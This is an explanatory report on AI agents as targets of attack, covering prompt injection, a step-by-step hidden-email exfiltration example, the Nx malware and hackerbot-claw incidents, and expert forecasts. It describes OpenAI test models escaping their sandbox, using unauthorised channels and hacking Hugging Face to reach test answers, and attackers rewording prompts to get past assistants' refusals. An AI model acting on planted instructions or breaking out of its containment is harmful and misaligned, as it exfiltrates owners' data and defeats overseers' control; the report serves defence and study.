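# AI agents as targets of attack: the forecasts and the evidence for them

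## How an AI agent works and how it can be attacked

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by using tools such as a browser, an email account, a command line or a payment service. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Once a developer connects it to tools, its text can delete a file, pay an invoice or answer a customer. Companies now run agents on real accounts and data. Attackers have long targeted employees with phishing emails and fake phone calls, and many security specialists expect them to increasingly target the agents that read those employees' mail and use their logins.

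### The working cycle

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes the agent's work as a loop: plan, act, observe the result, adjust, and repeat until the task is done or a human has to step in. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, gives a more mechanical account of Codex, the coding agent made by OpenAI. Two pieces of software share the work. One is the model. The other is the harness, an ordinary program that sends text to the model and carries out what comes back. The cycle runs as follows:

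1. The user types a task. The harness puts it into a prompt, together with standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or search the web.
3. If the output is a tool request, the harness runs the tool.
4. The harness adds the tool's result to the prompt and sends the whole, now longer, text back to the model.
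5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request.

In Bolin's example, a user asks an agent to add a diagram to a project's README, the file that describes the project. The model first requests a command that prints the file, and the harness adds the file's contents to the prompt. One user request can lead to hundreds of such tool calls. The cycle itself doesn't require a person to read the tools' output before it is added to the prompt.

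An agent can change its plan in response to what it reads during a task. Users want this, because an agent that ignored everything it read after the first instruction would be of little use. Anthropic gives the example of an agent filing receipts from a business trip. When the expense system rejects a hotel charge for exceeding a nightly cap, the agent asks whether it may fetch the company's expense policy, then revises its plan to follow the policy.

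### What the model reads

The text the model reads at each step is called its context. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the context starts with a system message, the definitions of the tools and the developer's instructions. A description of what the agent may do on the computer follows, along with any standing instructions the user has saved in files and the name of the current folder. The user's request comes after that, followed by the growing record of tool calls and their results. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. From most to least weight, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant.

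Many agents also have a memory that lasts from one session to the next. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) explains that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, once had to save notes for later sessions by hand, but that the agent now saves relevant memories automatically. Something the agent picks up in one session can therefore affect an unrelated job days later.

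The developer and the user therefore each write part of the context, and the rest may come from anyone who can put up a web page or send an email. The model receives all of it as one sequence of text, and current models do not reliably distinguish instructions from material to work on.

### Where permissions come from

An agent's permissions determine which data it may read and which actions it may take without asking. Users set some of them. In Anthropic's Claude apps, for example, a user can mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked, so the agent might read a calendar freely but ask before sending an invitation. The organisation that deploys the agent sets others, mostly by choosing which accounts, keys and access tokens it gets. A mail server will do whatever a valid token permits, whoever prompted the request.

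Organisations often give agents more access than they need. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, in guidance written in 2026 with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The agencies add that some organisations check an agent's permissions only once, when they install it.

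Where a limit is enforced also matters. The model may not follow a prompt that forbids the agent to touch a folder, but a block in the harness or the operating system applies whatever the model produces. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, recommends limits outside the model's reasoning that no manipulation of the context can override. Such limits can still leave some tools uncovered. The sandbox in Codex, a restricted environment for running commands, covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, have to enforce their own limits.

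### Prompt injection and agent hijacking

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places them in content the agent will read while working, such as a web page, an email or a code comment.

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes text that it should have treated as data. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that people now use the term for any trick that makes a chatbot say something embarrassing, which he calls jailbreaking and considers a separate problem. The person who jailbreaks a chatbot is usually its user, whereas the user in an indirect prompt injection is an innocent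 party who asked for something ordinary.

Direct injection can still do harm when the person typing has fewer permissions than the agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners imagine an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, which the insider could not have deleted alone. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a trusted program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

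The first systematic account of the indirect form came from Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person at the keyboard. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an application which retrieves text from elsewhere removes that requirement, since the attacker need only plant instructions where the application is likely to find them. They sorted the ways of delivering such text:

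- leaving it on public pages for a search to pick up;
- emailing it to an assistant;
- tricking users into pasting it themselves;
- hiding it in images, or in a short first instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one.

They also classified the damage as data theft, fraud, intrusion, malware, distorted summaries or denial of service. Their demonstrations worked against Microsoft's GPT-4-based Bing Chat, code-completion tools, and applications they had built for the purpose. Text hidden from human visitors to a web page could steer the model in Bing's browser sidebar. Willison (2023) called the paper the most thorough review of prompt injection yet.

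Most of the systems Greshake and colleagues could attack in early 2023 did little besides produce text. They already expected attacks in which an assistant reads an email, looks up personal data and sends it out, and a worm that spreads as one assistant emails the hostile text to the next. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) describe what agents changed. A chatbot with web search can also encounter planted instructions, but an agent draws on more sources with less supervision and can act directly on what it reads. A filter can catch a harmful sentence before anyone sees it, but a payment or an email is much harder to take back once it has gone out.

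When an attack of this kind succeeds, the agent acts for the attacker with its owner's permissions. This result is called agent hijacking. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), instead uses the term for the attack itself, which it treats as a type of indirect prompt injection. But it uses the same test for success, counting an agent as hijacked if it encounters the planted instructions during a legitimate task and completes the attacker's task.

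### Other ways in

Planted text gets most of the attention, but there are at least four other routes:

- A malicious add-on or tool: an attacker publishes a tool under nearly the same name as a well-known one, and a company connects its agent to the wrong one.
- Poisoned memory: an agent retrieves a doctored document during a routine web search, stores a false note from it, and acts on the note weeks later in a different task.
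- Stolen agent credentials: a company gives several agents the same long-lived access key, and an intruder copies it and logs in as one of them.
- An ordinary software flaw in the agent's platform: a bug in the program that runs the agent lets an outsider execute commands on the machine, as a bug in any other server software might.

The first and third examples are based on guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre. The second is based on *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which also gives a real example of the fourth kind, the ShadowPrompt vulnerability in a browser extension for Claude. OWASP (2025), a foundation known for its lists of common software risks, includes hijacked goals, abused credentials, poisoned components and unexpected code execution as separate entries in its top ten risks for agents.

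These routes overlap. A malicious tool can run harmful code, and it can also deliver a prompt injection, because whatever it returns goes into the model's context. Chu notes that the instructions may also be in the tool's description, which the model reads when choosing what to use. An attacker who uses stolen keys or platform bugs may never have to deceive the model, so those two routes would stay open even if the model resisted every planted instruction.

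### A mailbox, step by step

Suppose an employee has an AI assistant that can search the company mailbox, read messages and send them. The employee asks for a summary of the day's mail. The model requests the day's messages, and the mail tool returns forty, including one from an unknown sender. That message looks like a supplier newsletter to a human reader, but it also contains instructions to the assistant, in white text on a white background, to find the messages about a pending contract and forward them to an outside address.

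The harness adds all forty messages to the context. If the model follows the instructions in the hidden passage, it first outputs a search for the contract, then a request to send an email. The employee had set sending to "always allow", so the harness sends the email. The model then writes the summary the employee asked for, but private data has already left the company.

The assistant already had permission to read, search and send, so the attacker did not have to guess a password or install anything. The harm came from the combination of these permissions, a feature of attacks on agents that Chu also stresses. The theft required three conditions at once, which Willison named the "lethal trifecta". The Frontier Model Forum uses a similar email case to show how removing any one of them blocks the theft.

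| Condition | In the mailbox | One way to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | The assistant reads mail from strangers | Process only mail from trusted senders |
| Access to something valuable | It can search the whole inbox | Narrow the part of the inbox it can open |
| A way to act or send | It can email anyone | Allow outgoing mail only to approved recipients |

Each remedy has a drawback. An assistant that skips strangers' mail will miss new customers, and the Forum concedes that narrower agents are less useful. The third condition also covers loading an image or opening a link, because, as Willison points out, a web request can carry the stolen text, so removing the send button is not enough. Willison's version is specifically about data theft. For an agent with access to a payment service, the target is money and the dangerous action is a transfer.

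The attack could also have failed. Models do not produce the same output every time, and this one might have ignored the passage. If sending had required approval, the employee would have seen a strange request to mail contract papers to an unknown address. That would probably have stopped the attack, though Anthropic acknowledges that users who face many such requests sometimes stop paying attention to them.

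### Who the victim is

The agent is the target of the attack. The attacker deceives it or takes it over, but it has no money or secrets of its own to lose. The victim is the person or organisation that bears the loss. This can be the agent's user, its owner or a third party.

In the mailbox case, the loss falls on the company, which owns the assistant and the contract, and perhaps on customers whose details were in the messages. The employee who asked for the summary may lose nothing. CAISI wrote test tasks in which the harm falls on different people. In one, the hijacked agent emails out the five largest files in the user's cloud storage, deletes the originals and sends the user a ransom demand. In another, it writes to everyone the user is due to meet, by name, with a link to supposed meeting notes that the attacker could control. These next victims may never have used an agent, and they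 trust the message because it comes from a colleague's real account.

Victims may also be slow to notice an attack. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a procurement agent with wide access to a company's finance system, email and contracts. An intruder compromises a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's authority to alter contracts and approve payments. In the company's logs, this looks like a trusted agent's routine work, which delays detection.

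## How attacks on agents differ from attacks that use AI

In the mailbox theft, the attacker ran no AI, but used a few lines of hidden text to exploit the company's own assistant, login and computing power. In many of the incidents that people called AI attacks in 2025 and 2026, the attacker instead ran the model and used it against other people's systems. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) divides research on agent security in a similar way, into threats to agents and the use of agents to attack or defend networks.

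Describing real incidents requires finer categories. *How AI is driving cybersecurity trends in 2027* (Gibson, 2026) summarises a bulletin in which the security company Kaspersky lists AI as a tool of attackers, an entry point for attacks and an accidental cause of incidents. Kaspersky's own statistics show AI in a fourth role, as a lure.

- Tool: the attacker runs an AI system against people, software or networks.
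- Target: the attacker deceives or takes over someone else's agent, or steals its access.
- Lure: malware poses as a popular AI product, and a person installs it.
- Accidental culprit: an agent breaks into a system without any attacker directing it.

### The tool: espionage with Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

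Human operators chose the targets. Their software split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and passed these to several instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also posed as employees of security firms running defensive tests. In a typical sequence, Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw and write code to exploit it, and a human took two to ten minutes to review the result and approve the next step. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

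The attackers therefore deceived the model, much as a hijacker would, but they were running the agent themselves. It had no access to the targets until it found a way in, so the deception got the agent to work for them but did not give them anyone else's permissions. This is why the campaign counts as an attack using AI rather than an attack on an agent.

*Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, an analysis by the research firm Forrester, disputes that the operation was fully autonomous, since humans still made the key decisions. Claude also sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

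### The tool a year later

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, covers systems that need fewer human decisions, including exploit_agent, a framework that Google's analysts found on a server its operator had left exposed. According to Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, the system compares a program's code before and after a security patch, identifies the flaw the patch fixed, then writes and launches an attack on it. Google had never before seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws. The server also held stolen data, according to OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado*, and its operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

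Other groups used open-source frameworks written for security testing. Google saw one of these, CAIRN, in activity against the US aerospace sector, according to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*. Google distinguished all these cases from an intrusion in which AI handles every stage. According to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told reporters that attackers were mostly exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a larger scale.

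### The lure: fake AI products

From January to early May 2026, Kaspersky (2026) detected more than 92,000 attacks in which malware or "potentially unwanted applications" posed as AI agents and services. Fake ChatGPT applications made up 49 percent of them, and fake Claude and Gemini applications made up 18 percent each. In one campaign, a hacking group known as Silver Fox distributed fake Claude installers for Windows, macOS and Linux. Running one gave the group lasting access to the computer.

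The victim in these cases is a person who wanted an AI tool and downloaded the wrong file. The attack needs no AI model and would work just as well with any other fashionable product. Older lures are still more common. In a separate count limited to small and medium-sized businesses, Kaspersky (2026) reported blocking almost 415,000 attacks from January to April that used fake versions of communication apps such as Zoom and Microsoft Teams. That is over four times the AI figure, from a narrower group of customers.

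### The accidental culprit: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 an unknown AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software, then gained higher privileges and moved through the internal network. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the intruder took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, from which Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reports that the company at first believed the intruder was the "agentic attacker" the industry had been forecasting.

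On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the intruder was its own system. The company had been testing how well several models with reduced safeguards could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* dates the break-in to 11 July and says the models were looking for the answers to the test and reached the production database that held them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model. It also says the models communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited flaws in shared infrastructure to get online.

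Nobody had hijacked these agents, and no person had chosen Hugging Face as a target. OpenAI had the clearest chance to prevent the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. It also reports that the models reached other outside systems. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident in November 2026, alleging inadequate safeguards. OpenAI rejects the allegations.

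### Comparing the two kinds of attack

The table compares an attack that uses AI with the hijacking of an agent. Stealing an agent's keys is like hijacking it in most respects, except that the thief does not need to deceive a model.

| | Attack using AI | Hijacking an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs and pays for the model | Usually the attacker, sometimes through stolen access | The agent's owner |
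| Whose credentials | Ones the attacker finds or steals along the way | The agent's own, valid from the start |
| Skill needed | Running an attack framework, which may be ready-made | Knowing what the agent reads and can do, and wording text it will follow |
| What the logs show | Often fast, heavy traffic from an outsider | A known agent doing things it may do |
| Who can intervene | The model's provider, if it hosts the model; the system under attack | The agent's owner; the website that carries the planted text |
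| Defences that help most | Patches, strong logins, detection of automated traffic | Narrow permissions, approval for risky actions, keeping secrets away from untrusted text |

Some attackers break into a company's cloud account to use its AI models at the company's expense or resell access to them, which security specialists call LLMjacking. OKDIARIO reports from Google's November findings that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and that the worst abuse reached $1 million. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes an earlier Google report on an intruder who used a leaked access token to set up AI services and powerful computers inside a victim's cloud account. The victim pays in both examples, but nobody has deceived an agent. The thief wants computing power and may use it to attack someone else.

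Attacks that use AI now take less preparation than they once did. The group that Anthropic caught was well funded and had built its own framework around ordinary security-testing tools. By November 2026 the FBI was warning about ARTEX, a free framework that lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once. According to the alert, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), criminals were using ARTEX by August. Hijacking an agent requires different knowledge. The attacker may need no exploit code, but even a well-written instruction fails if the agent never reads it or lacks permission to carry it out.

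Speed often reveals an attacking AI. At the peak of the espionage campaign, Claude made thousands of requests, several per second, which no human operator could have done. Google's analysts also found that the new frameworks leave traces in network traffic and code. This difference from hijacking is smaller later in an intrusion, however. Claude collected passwords and certificates inside its targets' networks and logged in with them. A login with a stolen password can look as legitimate to the system that accepts it as a login by a hijacked agent.

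The model's provider has most power over the first kind of attack. Anthropic banned the spies' accounts as it identified them over ten days, and Forrester argues that only AI vendors can see enough of their customers' activity to expose such a campaign. But a provider can't ban an attacker who runs a model on their own computer. Google found exploit_agent connected to locally hosted models as well as commercial ones, and Kaspersky expects providers' controls to have little effect on attackers as open models improve.

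A hijacked agent runs on a legitimate customer's account, so if the provider closes the account, it stops the agent but also cuts off the victim. The owner is better placed to act and can pause the agent, revoke its access tokens and check what it did. A website that carries the text that hijacked the agent can delete it. A website that receives the agent's requests has a harder job, because the agent really does represent a customer. Forrester recommends software that judges automated visitors by their origin, behaviour and apparent intent. It expects malicious and hijacked agents to disguise themselves in similar ways.

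The best defences differ for the same reason. Patching software quickly removes the flaw that exploit_agent looks for, but planted instructions can work even on fully updated software. Limiting credentials helps against both kinds of attack. Forrester notes that the espionage campaign relied on a loop of collecting credentials, testing them and moving on, which short-lived credentials would interrupt. An agent is also less useful to a hijacker if its token expires quickly and opens only one folder.

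### The confused deputy

The confused deputy, a trusted program tricked into misusing its authority, is decades older than language models. In the textbook example, a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run) had permission to write to a system's billing file, but its users did not. Users could choose the name of the file in which the compiler saved its output, and when one of them entered the billing file's name, the compiler overwrote the billing file. The operating system had checked whether the compiler could write to that file, but had no way to check on whose behalf it was writing.

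An agent has a broader version of the same weakness. The compiler took a file name from its user, but an agent may take a whole task from any text it reads, including text written by a stranger.

A hijacked agent's actions look authorised because the agent uses its own valid credentials. When a mailbox assistant is hijacked, for example, the mail server accepts its token and never receives the model's context, which contains the hidden instruction. An intruder with a stolen password may connect from an unfamiliar place or device, but the hijacked assistant connects from its usual machine with its usual software. An investigator can distinguish hijacked actions from legitimate ones only with a record that links each action to what the agent had just read, or by noticing that an action makes no sense for the task.

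### Malware that puts an installed assistant to work

Some attacks don't fit into one column of the table. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a set of programming tools with about six million installs a week. Strumpflohner gives the Nx team's account in *S1ngularity*. The attackers hid commands in the title of a proposed code change, and an automated workflow on GitHub, the code-sharing site, ran them with the project's permissions. This gave the attackers a way to get the token the team used to publish new versions. The malicious versions stayed online for four hours.

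None of that required AI, but the attack did use AI once a developer installed one of the malicious versions. The malware collected access tokens and other secrets by itself, and also looked for three command-line AI assistants: Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It started any it found with settings meant to skip the usual requests for approval, and told them to list files likely to hold something valuable. It then uploaded what it had collected to public pages under the victim's GitHub account.

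*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, measured how much the assistants contributed. About half of the victims had at least one assistant installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and refusals became more common when the attackers reworded their instructions as an authorised security test. Gemini's default limits on folder access blocked almost a quarter of its runs. In many other runs, the assistants searched only Nx's own folder and returned harmless files.

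The AI step got data out in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets in the 20,000 files taken this way, while the first phase of the attack exposed more than 2,000 in all. The attackers later used stolen GitHub tokens to make over 6,700 private code repositories public.

The Nx attackers took control of other people's agents and used the owners' subscriptions and permissions, so this part of the incident meets the definition of an attack on an agent. But the agents were mainly a convenient search tool and gave the attackers little they didn't already have. The malware was already running under the developer's account and could have searched the same files with ordinary code.

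### Attacking agents against defending agents

In February and March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked a series of public software projects. The security firm Pillar Security says the account was created on 20 February. The account described itself as an autonomous research agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It looked for automated workflows that ran an outsider's code or commands with the project's own permissions, the kind of mistake that had exposed Nx.

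Two of the projects the bot attacked used AI agents in their workflows, and it tried to manipulate those agents. The first agent reviewed proposed code changes for a project called ambient-code. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the bot replaced a file of standing instructions, which the reviewer loads as trusted guidance. The new instructions told the reviewer to alter the project's documentation, save the change and post a false approval. This was a textbook attempt to create a confused deputy. The bot could not change the project directly, but the reviewer's workflow had permission to do so and accepted requests from any GitHub user.

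The reviewer, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the trick, refused, and warned the project's maintainers. A second, subtler version also failed. Even if the reviewer had been deceived, it could not have saved the change, because the workflow let it run only a few commands for reading and commenting. The system also kept the reviewer's reasoning and tool calls from the second review, so investigators could see what it had read and why it refused.

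The other agent sorted bug reports for Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes two false reports from the bot. In one, the bot told the agent to relabel every open report, and in the other, to add the attacker to the list of people responsible for the code. The agent ignored both instructions. The wording of the reports showed that the attacker knew some of the agent's defensive instructions.

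The bot failed to deceive two companies' agents but had more success with ordinary software flaws. In another Datadog project, it hid a command in a file name, and a workflow ran the command, allowing the bot to add a harmless change on a separate branch. Datadog's company-wide rules protected the main code, and no secrets leaked. The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used security scanner. The bot stole an access token, which someone then used to take over the project, delete years of releases and publish a suspicious version of Trivy's add-on for a code editor. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the add-on contained code designed to make a developer's local AI agent collect and send out sensitive information. The Nx attack used the same method.

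Accounts differ on how many projects the bot targeted and broke into, and on how autonomous it was. Sharma's introduction gives at least four successful break-ins among seven targets, but the fuller account gives at least six. If the higher number is right, the bot ran its code in every project except the one with the AI reviewer. Hamsen and colleagues, who worked from the account's activity log, counted nine projects. Robinson's security advisory, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (2026), calls the campaign autonomous, but grith's *AI Agent Backdoors Trivy Security Scanner, Weaponizes a VS Code Extension* mentions Pillar Security's view that a human may have guided it. The claim about the model comes from the attacker's profile.

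### Why incident counts blur the difference

A headline figure for "AI agent attacks" could include hackerbot-claw as one campaign using AI or as at least four break-ins. It could also include the campaign's four failed attempts to deceive defending agents, or the unknown number of developers whose assistants the Trivy add-on may have used.

Google's November report describes a similar mixture within one operation. Suspected North Korean hackers used AI-generated pictures for fake recruiter profiles and persuaded employees of cryptocurrency firms to run malicious scripts. Once inside, they changed the Claude Code settings in the firms' internal projects so that launching the assistant could download a backdoor. The hackers used AI first to deceive people, then turned the victims' own coding assistant into a way to spread the intrusion. They still got in through people, so this case is not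 evidence that agents have replaced people as the first point of attack.

Public databases and summaries don't always keep such distinctions. The OECD's incident monitor entry *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026) labels criminals' use of agents an "AI Incident". The label doesn't distinguish this from a case in which criminals hijack a company's agent. Gibson's summary of the Kaspersky bulletin cites the 92,000 attacks disguised as AI products as evidence that the danger to businesses adopting AI is already tangible, although a fake installer can infect a company that has no agents.

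Accidents can also be mistaken for attacks. Until OpenAI came forward, the Hugging Face break-in looked like the work of a criminal using an AI tool, and a count made that week would have recorded it that way. Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* reports a forecast that agents will become the main victims of hacking, but acknowledges that many recent incidents involved agents acting in unintended ways. Anyone counting incidents to test such forecasts has to establish whose agent was involved, whether an attacker controlled it, and whether that control gave the attacker anything new.

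## What experts have predicted

Forecasts about AI agents and security are often as ambiguous as the incident counts. Some forecasters expect attackers to hijack other people's agents, others expect attackers to run their own, and a few use wording that covers both. Their claims range from the cautious one that agents are worth attacking to the bold one that attackers will stop concentrating on people.

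### Gartner's 25 percent

On 22 October 2024 Gartner, a firm that sells research and advice to technology managers, announced ten predictions, including that by 2028 companies would trace a quarter of enterprise breaches to "AI agent abuse, from both external and malicious internal actors" (Gartner, 2024). Gartner reasoned that agents would greatly enlarge companies' attack surface, meaning all the places where an attacker could get in, and that companies already could not see much of this surface. The announcement does not explain how Gartner arrived at the figure or estimate the share in 2024.

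Gartner's term "abuse" covers more than attacks on agents. Its explanation mentions outsiders and disgruntled employees who "create AI agents to carry out nefarious activities". An employee who builds an agent to copy the customer database is using AI as a tool, not attacking an agent. Daryl Plummer, Gartner's chief of research, came closer to describing agents as targets when he commented on another of the ten predictions, that 40 percent of chief information officers would demand "guardian agents" by 2028 to oversee other agents. He said that attacks on agents would be "a new threat surface" in the near term, and that guardrails, filters and human oversight could not guarantee that agents always act appropriately.

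### Forecasts for 2026

Google published its forecast for 2026 on 4 November 2025. In *Preparing for Threats to Come*, a summary written for Google's threat intelligence group, Greenberg (2025) called prompt injection a "critical and growing threat" and told readers to "expect a significant rise in targeted attacks on enterprise AI systems". According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the reasoning was that companies were building language models into everyday work, and a successful injection could bypass internal controls and lead to a large data breach. Greenberg wrote that the forecasts came from trends and data Google's staff were already seeing.

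The forecast covers one year, but Greenberg's summary gives no count for 2025 and doesn't define "significant". "Enterprise AI systems" could also include a chatbot without tools. Google expected attacks on people to get worse as attacks on AI systems increased, with criminals cloning the voices of executives and IT staff for fraudulent phone calls.

Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, went much further three weeks later. Its *6 Predictions for the AI Economy* predicts that in 2026 adversaries "will no longer make humans their primary target" and will instead "look to compromise the agents." A shorter version, *2026 Predictions for Autonomous AI*, dated 25 November 2025, predicts that attackers "will stop focusing on humans".

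Palo Alto Networks reasoned that agents run all the time, that companies trust them implicitly, and that a badly configured agent may have privileged access to critical data and systems. It said an attacker could use one well-written prompt injection to gain an "autonomous insider" able to make trades, delete backups or copy the whole customer database. It also argued that companies were adopting agents faster than they were securing them. It cited a Gartner forecast that 40 percent of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by 2026, and research in which only 6 percent of organisations had an advanced AI security strategy.

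The longer document says that machine identities outnumber human employees by 82 to 1, but the shorter version gives this ratio as 82 autonomous agents for every human. A machine identity is any account or key that software uses to log in, so a nightly backup program has one even though it contains no language model. The original figure shows how many non-human logins companies have to manage, but it is a poor guide to how many agents there are to attack.

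The first prediction on the company's list also fits poorly with the claim about humans. The company predicts real-time deepfakes of chief executives that other executives cannot tell from the real person. Commands forged this way could trigger automated systems, but many would work by deceiving an employee.

Forrester's *Predictions 2026* forecasts that a company's own agents will cause a public breach, even without an attacker, and that the company will then dismiss employees. Forrester was concerned that agents without proper guardrails may sacrifice accuracy for speed, and that a cascade of failures would then expose data. In a separate list of threats for 2026, Forrester warned of nearly autonomous attacks by a nation state and of employees' personal agents, which could enter a company through browsers and inboxes and become "shadow operators" there.

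### Gartner's new forecasts and its change of wording

Between March and June 2026, Gartner made three more forecasts about AI security incidents. Two use 25 percent and the year 2028, so they are easy to confuse with each other and with the forecast from 2024.

On 17 March, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028 half of all enterprise incident response effort would go to incidents involving custom-built AI applications. Incident response is the work of containing an incident and repairing the damage. Gartner analyst Christopher Mixter said that companies often deploy these applications before testing them fully, and that most security teams have no clear process for AI incidents, so each one can take longer to resolve. The forecast is about effort, so a few slow cases could make it come true. It could also count incidents in which nobody attacked the AI application.

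On 9 April Gartner (2026) predicted that 25 percent of enterprise generative AI applications would have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9 percent in 2025. It also expected 15 percent to have at least one major incident a year by 2029, up from 3 percent. These forecasts have starting values, which makes them easier to check than the others. The share with frequent minor incidents would have to grow by about 41 percent a year, and the share with major incidents by about 50 percent a year.

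In April, Gartner attributed its forecast to the spread of MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools. Its analyst Aaron Lord said that MCP's designers had put interoperability, ease of use and flexibility first, so security mistakes can appear unless someone watches continuously. Gartner advised companies to treat any agent that combines sensitive data, untrusted content and outside communication as a "no-go zone". Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. The forecast covers data exposed through ordinary use as well as through attacks.

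On 1 June, Gartner (2026) updated its 2024 prediction. It now predicted that by 2028 a quarter of breaches would "vector through agent-based attack surfaces due to poor machine identities" and a lack of "context-aware policy controls". Such controls check what an agent is doing and for whom, as well as whether its login is valid. Gartner argued that companies had built their login systems for human users with fixed roles, and that these systems could not handle thousands or millions of machine identities operating continuously.

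The June forecast has the same number and year as the 2024 version but describes something different. The 2024 version was about people who abuse agents, including agents they built themselves. In the June version, attackers get into a company through an agent because the company manages logins and permissions poorly. The table applies both versions to typical breaches. Gartner published no such list, so the answers follow from its wording.

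| Breach | 2024: "AI agent abuse" | June 2026: "agent-based attack surfaces" |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider hijacks a company's agent with a planted email | Counts | Counts, if weak permissions let it happen |
| A thief copies an agent's access key and logs in with it | Probably counts | Counts |
| An employee builds an agent to steal files | Counts | Unclear |
| Spies run their own agent against a company that has none | Counts, on Gartner's explanation | Doesn't count |
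| An agent with too much access leaks data by mistake | Probably doesn't count | Unclear |

The successful intrusions in the Claude Code espionage campaign fit the explanation Gartner gave in 2024 but not the 2026 version, because the spies did not enter through their victims' agents. A year with many such campaigns could therefore fulfill the old forecast but not the new one.

The June announcement does not mention the earlier wording. Neither version makes clear whether "by 2028" means breaches during that year or all breaches up to then. If attacks on agents are growing, the share for 2028 alone would be higher than the share for the whole period.

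### "Agents getting hacked, not people"

"You're going to start to see agents getting hacked, not people," Dave Gerry, the chief executive of Bugcrowd, told Axios in August 2026. He said this would become "the No. 1 attack vector" (an attack vector is the route by which an attacker first gets in). Bugcrowd organises outside researchers to look for security flaws in its customers' systems. Gerry spoke at the Black Hat security conference, shortly after OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke into Hugging Face, and Axios published the interview in September.

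Gerry expected the growth to come in companies, because most agents work there, and not among agents that consumers run for themselves. The main reason was the access that people have given agents, "the crown jewels to everything", to make their own lives easier. Gerry also pointed to software that a company approved years ago and whose maker has since added AI. The security team may never have assessed the new agent, and it becomes harder to keep track of what is on the network. Gerry thought it "inevitable" that criminals would use such agents to reach sensitive systems and steal data.

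Axios paraphrased Gerry's prediction more mildly, writing that the victims of hacks will "no longer just be humans". This implies that agents will join people as targets, whereas Gerry's "not people" suggests that agents will replace them. Gerry set no date, so if phishing is still far ahead at the end of 2027, Gerry can say the change is yet to come.

### Forecasts for 2027

Google (2026) published its outlook for 2027 on 11 November, with contributions from leaders at Google, Google Cloud and Mandiant, its incident response business. Steve Ledzian, who is responsible for security technology at Google Cloud and Mandiant in Japan and the Asia-Pacific region, named two main trends for the year, according to the Thai news site Posttoday (2026). One is fully autonomous attack frameworks, which can carry out an attack once an operator gives them a target. The other is attack tools that hide better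 and act more precisely, so that existing detection systems find them less often.

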